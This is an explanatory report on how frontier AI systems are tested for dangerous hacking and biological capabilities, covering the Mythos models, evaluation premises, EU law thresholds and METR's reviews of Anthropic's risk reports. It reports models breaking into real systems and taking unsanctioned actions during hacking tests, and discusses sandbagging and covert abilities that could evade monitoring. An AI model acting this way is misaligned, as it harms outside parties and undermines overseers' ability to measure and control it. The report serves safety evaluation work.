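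The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. This is only modest evidence, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. The results from curl, a heavily audited code library, are more persuasive. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before, and Mythos Preview found one minor new flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance at exploiting flaws. Its advantage at finding them probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

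### Whether benchmarks revealed the leap and whether anyone foresaw it

Benchmarks revealed the leap once people combined them, but much of the evidence came from tests that appeared after the announcement. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for the model when it released the model to partners. Two harder benchmarks appeared over the following weeks. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and checks for 16 separate stages of an attack. Mythos Preview reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code, on 21 of the flaws. No other model reached that stage on any flaw with the standard software, though one did on two flaws with a private scaffold.

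ExploitGym gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the tests of both models, but academic groups led the work on both benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that much of Mythos Preview's lead on the hacking index comes from these two benchmarks, AISI's simulated networks and a benchmark of attacks on financial contracts. An index built in April from Cybench and CyberGym alone would have shown a much smaller lead.

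People had predicted that models would get better at hacking. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 6 March 2026) reported that Claude's success rate had doubled in six months on Cybench and in four months on CyberGym. Willison wrote that he had sensed, a few days before the announcement, that an industry-wide reckoning was coming.

Neither AISI's trend estimate nor Anthropic's published assessment of its previous model predicted a jump of this size in April. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. A month before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic's team had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them,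 which was accurate but turned out to be a poor guide to the next model. The signs of unusual general ability during training were probably the best available warning, and only Anthropic could see them.

### The later Mythos models

Graham had told Axios that rivals would have models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Anthropic itself put one on general release after two months. On 9 June it announced a new model in two forms. Mythos 5, for trusted partners, lacks the safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. Fable 5, for everyone, is the same model with programs that detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had written earlier, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that to its knowledge no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. By June it judged that breaking Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking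 was extremely difficult but possible.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two June models describes Mythos 5's general capabilities as on the expected trend and its hacking skill as only modestly above Mythos Preview's. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, according to figures Epoch AI collected. Anthropic reports that in a later experiment with known flaws, Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours and Opus 4.8 wrote two.

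In September, Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests. By then Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because its models had misbehaved during hacking evaluations.

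## Designing dangerous-capability tests for general systems

Safety evaluators don't reward record scores, so a model can't escape their notice just by coming second on every test. But they adopted much of the leaderboard method, including fixed questions, automatic marking and pass marks. Some newer tests have moved away from this, though how far depends on the developer.

### From question sets to human trials

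WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, published in 2024, is one of the most leaderboard-like safety tests. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. It excludes questions whose answers would be dangerous, so it measures knowledge closely related to weapons work. A high score doesn't show that a model could guide anyone through that work. A low score isn't very reassuring either, because a model with a search engine can look up what it doesn't know.

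Hacking tests often use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated system. These puzzles require the model to take actions, but unlike real attacks, each has a known solution and a fixed starting point.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the tests that developers had reported for their leading models by late 2025.

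| Model | Biology tests | Hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Long virology tasks for agents, picture-based virology questions, evading checks on DNA orders | Cybench, CyberGym, 23 private puzzles, simulated networks of 25–50 machines |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Long questions on five stages of making a biological threat, laboratory troubleshooting, outside tests | Puzzles, five simulated networks, outside tests |
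| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | WMDP and other multiple-choice sets, open questions from experts | Three sets of puzzles, eight challenges on separate skills |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | WMDP and other question sets | WMDP, Cybench |

Meta reported that it ran expert-designed tests on Llama 4 but gave no details of the biological and chemical tests. The institute found no mention of biology tests for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

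On this evidence, xAI's tests were still similar to leaderboard benchmarks, while Anthropic and OpenAI had added tests that look more like real work. A developer may test more than it publishes.

Two other methods depend less on fixed items. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model by whatever means they like, and can change their approach when one fails. In a human trial, some people attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task with the model and others attempt it without. The result is the uplift:

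U = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

A trial comes closest to measuring what an evaluator wants to know, because it includes the person using the model. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited concerning results from such trials as one reason for the strong biological safeguards on the company's models. But trials need many people. If a model doubled a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10%, a tester would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

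A leaderboard's fixed protocol makes comparisons fair, but a safety evaluator needs an upper bound on what a model could do for somebody. If one model hacks well only with a special debugger, the safety evaluator would have to supply that debugger, even though the leaderboard's organisers would have to refuse it.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The 3% limit also applies only to the way the evaluator used the model.

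### What a rule-out claim assumes

A low score supports a rule-out claim only with the help of four premises:

- Coverage: the test includes the route by which someone would do harm.
- Elicitation: the evaluators got about as much out of the model as an attacker could.
- Transfer: the result would be much the same in the real setting.
- Margin: the model falls far enough short that later improvements won't close the gap before the next test.

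Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the most thorough case against these premises in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. They accept that tests establish lower bounds on a system's capabilities, but argue that tests can't establish upper bounds, and that more thorough testing won't change this as long as evaluators rely on observed behaviour.

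A test's coverage depends on which capabilities its designer can imagine. A model learns from different material than people do, so it may be strong in areas where no human expert is. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might identify biological threats that people would miss.

Barnett and Thiergart cite the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores under Naptime as an example of elicitation. They also describe a problem that better tools wouldn't solve. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe, yet learn what it lacks from material in its input while it works. The evaluator would have to predict what the model could learn during an attack as well as what it can already do.

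They are less pessimistic about misuse than about models acting on their own. To test for misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the potential misuser at getting dangerous work out of the model. They can have advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model. Those advantages disappear once someone steals or publishes the model's weights (its internal parameters). A rule-out claim is therefore much easier to defend for amateurs than for a government whose hacking teams could steal the weights.

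A misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, is harder to test because it might be able to use its abilities better than any evaluator can. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning won't help if the hidden ability is an attack no human has thought of, because nobody can demonstrate it.

A system can perform better or worse in the real world than in a test. AISI's undefended networks were easier targets than many real ones. But a real attacker can ask colleagues for help or pick a weaker target, and test rules often exclude both.

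Evaluators have tried to provide a safety margin by testing for precursors, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the precursor appears first, and early enough for someone to test for it. A single change, such as a better way of reasoning, might produce both abilities at once. Developers also extend rule-out claims to models that don't exist yet. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic applied its finding about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a stated scope.

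Some invented numbers show how the first three premises combine. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. If it does, the test will reveal this only if the test covers the right route (80% likely), the elicitation is good enough (70%) and the ability works in the test as it would in reality (90%). If these are independent, the test catches a dangerous model with probability

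0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

Assume that a harmless model always gets a low score. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous is then

(0.2 × 0.496) / (0.2 × 0.496 + 0.8) = 0.11

The test therefore roughly halves the estimated risk. Perfect elicitation would lower the figure only to 6.5%, because the other two premises would still be uncertain. Raising confidence in all three premises to 95% would lower it to 3.4%. An evaluator who puts all their effort into better elicitation will soon gain more by looking for routes the test has missed.

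Barnett and Thiergart are right that none of this amounts to proof, but they go too far when they treat a failure to find an ability as little evidence on its own. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the evaluators tried. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers, has a more practical standard. The evaluator looks for a task that anyone with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do, then tries to show that the model "robustly" can't do it, even with fine-tuning, good tools and several copies working together. If a model fails at something that easy after that much effort, most people would reasonably conclude that it can't do the harder thing. In late 2026, such tasks are hard to find for the best models.

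### Triggers based on general capability

The sample policy is for developers whose models are behind the frontier, and it starts with tests that are easy to run. The developer must also run a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations, which take more work, unless three conditions hold. The model must score below set marks on general benchmarks such as the exam MMLU and the mathematics test MATH. It must also score below set marks on easy-to-run tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research. And the developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

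The general benchmarks are useful because they can trigger full testing of a model that has shown no sign of a dangerous skill. Claude Mythos Preview is the best argument for using them, since its hacking ability apparently followed from general improvement. Developers can track general ability with tests that almost all of them run anyway, whereas waiting for a high hacking score works only if they have chosen the right hacking test.

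METR leaves the marks blank and advises setting them conservatively below the best scores of early 2024. How far below can determine whether a developer tests a general system further. In the earlier ten-task example, the record on every task was 90 and the generalist scored 80 on each. If a developer set the marks at the record, the generalist would fall below all ten and would not be tested further, but it would exceed all ten if the marks were set at 75.

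But each specialist would also exceed one mark, which is enough under METR's rule. Any high score therefore triggers full testing, whether or not the model is broadly capable. That bias is sensible for a safety rule, but it sends many narrow, harmless models to full testing. A capability index, or a count of the marks a model exceeds, would identify generalists more precisely, but the developer would then need a separate rule for dangerous narrow models.

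The policy also sometimes lets a developer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability because another model with similar general capabilities has already gone through the tests. This is reasonable if the two models had similar training, but risky if one had extra training in hacking, which can barely change its score on a general index.

### Generality in EU law

The EU's AI Act puts a trigger of this kind into law. It defines a general-purpose AI model, without mentioning test scores, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission offered a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language or turn text into images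 or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if its training took ten times that many operations.

The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties, including evaluations, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On its own, this criterion works like a leaderboard, because it depends on what the best current models can do. But the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets it, so the duties can begin before anyone has compared the model with others. The Commission can also add a model on other grounds, including how many tasks it can do without further training and how readily it learns new ones. These criteria are much closer to a measure of breadth than a top leaderboard score is.

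A compute threshold appeals to regulators because the developer knows the figure before training ends, and a poor prompt can't make it look smaller. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, and letting a finished model reason for longer can improve its answers without adding to the training total.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act describes what the evaluations should involve. Independent experts wrote it in 2025, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

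Several of the code's commitments correspond closely to the premises of a rule-out claim. Signatories agree to match the elicitation that a relevant attacker could manage, including tools, computing budget and fine-tuning, and to reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers. They also agree to include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for under-elicitation. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far. The code leaves a lot to judgement, so two companies could both follow it and run very different tests.

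### Elicitation, open-ended search and whole attacks

METR and AISI both publish guidance on elicitation, and the large developers follow parts of it. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. Google DeepMind took a more leaderboard-like approach when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's skill at AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google ran the model in METR's standard software with minimal adjustment. This makes the score easy to compare with other models' scores, but does little to find the model's best performance. Google also left out two of the tests because they needed internet access.

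Open-ended search addresses coverage, which elicitation can't. Evaluators give a model broad problems and see what it can do, instead of testing whether it can do a listed task. METR (2026) used eight such challenges in a progress report published in June, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. In September, it gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a task called Sunlight, which involves open-ended research and a written report, and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had 10 business days of access for all its tests.

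The results of these challenges are hard to quantify, but they can reveal weaknesses that a score would hide. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some programming tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. On a separate research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered. Both results, unlike their average, are relevant to whether the model could run a research project unsupervised.

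METR also counts public information about what AI does in the real world as evidence, including the notable absence of such information. If models could reliably do some valuable job, somebody would probably be using them for it and talking about it. This evidence takes almost no effort to gather and covers uses that no tester thought of. It works badly for criminal uses and for models that nobody outside the developer can use.

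Tests of whole attacks check whether a model can combine its skills. Anthropic built its simulated networks with Carnegie Mellon University to see whether a model could move from machine to machine over a long operation. Google's eight challenges instead tested four skills separately: scouting a target, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. Success rates on separate skills can overstate the ability of a model that would fail partway through a real attack. Scoring the whole attack as pass or fail can understate how much a model would help an attacker who could easily do the step it failed. An evaluator who is worried about people using the model therefore needs to record where each attempt stopped and whether a person could have continued from there.

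### Forecasts and retesting

Evaluators who write down the result they expect before testing can more easily recognize a surprising one. AISI had published its estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing before it tested Mythos Preview, so everyone could see that the model had broken the trend. Without an earlier forecast, evaluators can easily see any new score as roughly what they expected.

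Under METR's sample policy, a developer publishes the benchmark scores below which it is confident that a model isn't dangerous. Publishing them in advance makes it harder to move a threshold after a model has crossed it. Every three to six months, the developer also gives an outside auditor its estimates of how much training compute its future models would need to exceed each score. Google similarly sets an "alert threshold" below the level it considers dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level, which gave Google a warning to act on.

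A missed forecast like AISI's gives no advance warning, but it at least shows that evaluators have misjudged progress and should widen their margins.

Retesting deals with what happens after release, when people find better ways to use a model. Under METR's policy, the developer repeats the full tests at least every six months. It also repeats them for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one tested. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods.) Even six months is a long time at the current pace. If the length of hacking tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best models improve by a factor of about

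2^(6/4.7) = 2.4

between two tests. A model that could do half of a dangerous task in January might have a successor that could do all of it by July. A developer that releases models every two months would in practice have to test each one, which leaves less time for testing any of them properly.

### What thorough testing costs

Upper bounds on a model's capabilities take a lot of work to set because the evaluator has to keep inventing harder tasks. After its June tests of Mythos 5, METR wrote that it would have to develop more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. Each task needs people who can do it, or at least check it, and the next model may solve it within months.

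Testing a model at full strength is also dangerous. Evaluators usually turn off the safeguards against hacking to see what a model can do without them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic at first missed one of the four cases. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

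AISI had a worse experience with a capture-the-flag test of Mythos 5. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard in its hacking tests. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. That makes the tests safer but less like a real attack, so evaluators have to assume more about how well the skills they measure transfer to real systems. The four break-ins were good evidence of such transfer, because they showed that the models' skills worked on at least some systems that weren't built for a test.

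Most models that set off a general trigger will turn out to be harmless, and their developers will have paid for weeks of expert testing to find that out. The expense will be hardest on smaller developers. As cheap models improve, a threshold based on the best scores of early 2024 catches nearly every model, so it no longer helps evaluators decide which ones to examine. The developer can raise the threshold, but if it rises with each new record, the trigger starts to work like a leaderboard again. It would be better to set the threshold at the score of the weakest model that has caused concern in full testing, and keep it there until someone finds a reason to change it.

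The more serious objection is that general triggers can miss a dangerous specialized model. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help to design a more harmful virus while being unable to answer a question in English. It would score nothing on MMLU and probably wouldn't display "significant generality" under EU law. METR's policy has the separate condition on chemical and biological training data for this reason, and METR warns that biological design tools may need tests beyond those in its template. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, similarly set a separate compute threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ operations instead of the general 10²⁶.

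Separate rules for each type of training data are probably the right answer, though a crude one. They restrict harmless research tools too, and they don't cover specialised models in fields that nobody has listed. They also do little to address a general agent that uses a specialised biological model as a tool. Together, the two models could be more dangerous than either alone, and an evaluator who tests them separately would miss this.

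### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic now collects its evidence in periodic risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the case on misalignment as a series of numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities they could use without anyone noticing) and that its list of threats is good enough. Anthropic also lists ways the case could fail, which closely match the premises of a rule-out claim. The models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, those abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and the models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

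METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), gave a best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. The reviewers accepted this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

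Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The finding that the models were too limited to be very dangerous is less reassuring than it sounds. It gets weaker with every release, even if nothing else goes wrong, whereas a finding based on good safeguards can survive the arrival of a stronger model if the safeguards hold. It also relies on measuring the upper limit of a model's capabilities, which is the measurement evaluators are finding hardest to make. METR's own tasks had set no upper bound for Mythos 5, so the finding depended heavily on trends, open-ended tests and what Anthropic told METR.

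In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the automated R&D risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. By August, Anthropic rated this risk "low" but was noticeably less confident, because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

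METR then reviewed the August version with far more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low. But they cast doubt on whether Anthropic's tests could detect when a model had crossed the threshold.

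### The Mythos 5.2 biology tests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. It judged that the model hadn't reached its second biological and chemical threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons.

Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people had 16 hours to complete a difficult project with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have finished in time without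 the model. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

So the time saved had nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low. The participants' opinions are weaker evidence than they seem, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR's trial with programmers showed. The feasibility scores are better evidence for Anthropic's decision, because if a plan wouldn't work, it doesn't matter much that the model produced it in two days instead of fifteen.

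Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed with the decision and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had carried the model over the threshold. But he objected to the method. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the failures that now hold these models back, leading to a step change, and he wasn't convinced that this kind of exercise would catch it in advance. He also wanted Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

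His worry fits a job that needs several things to go right. If judgement is the one weak step, large gains elsewhere will hardly move the feasibility score, but a modest gain in judgement could then raise it a lot. That gain might not require a new model. An expert user could supply the missing judgement, and the highest-rated report did come from a team of bacteriophage experts, though that is a single result. For other users, better software that checked each plan against the literature might supply some of it.

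The exercise could still give some warning if Anthropic scored judgement separately and tracked it across models. Anthropic could also give teams help with the weak step, such as an expert who corrects the model's errors of judgement, and measure how much feasibility rises. A large rise would mean only one obstacle was left. If Anthropic published its trigger number before it tested the next model, outsiders could check the decision, although they would still have to trust that the scenarios were the right ones.
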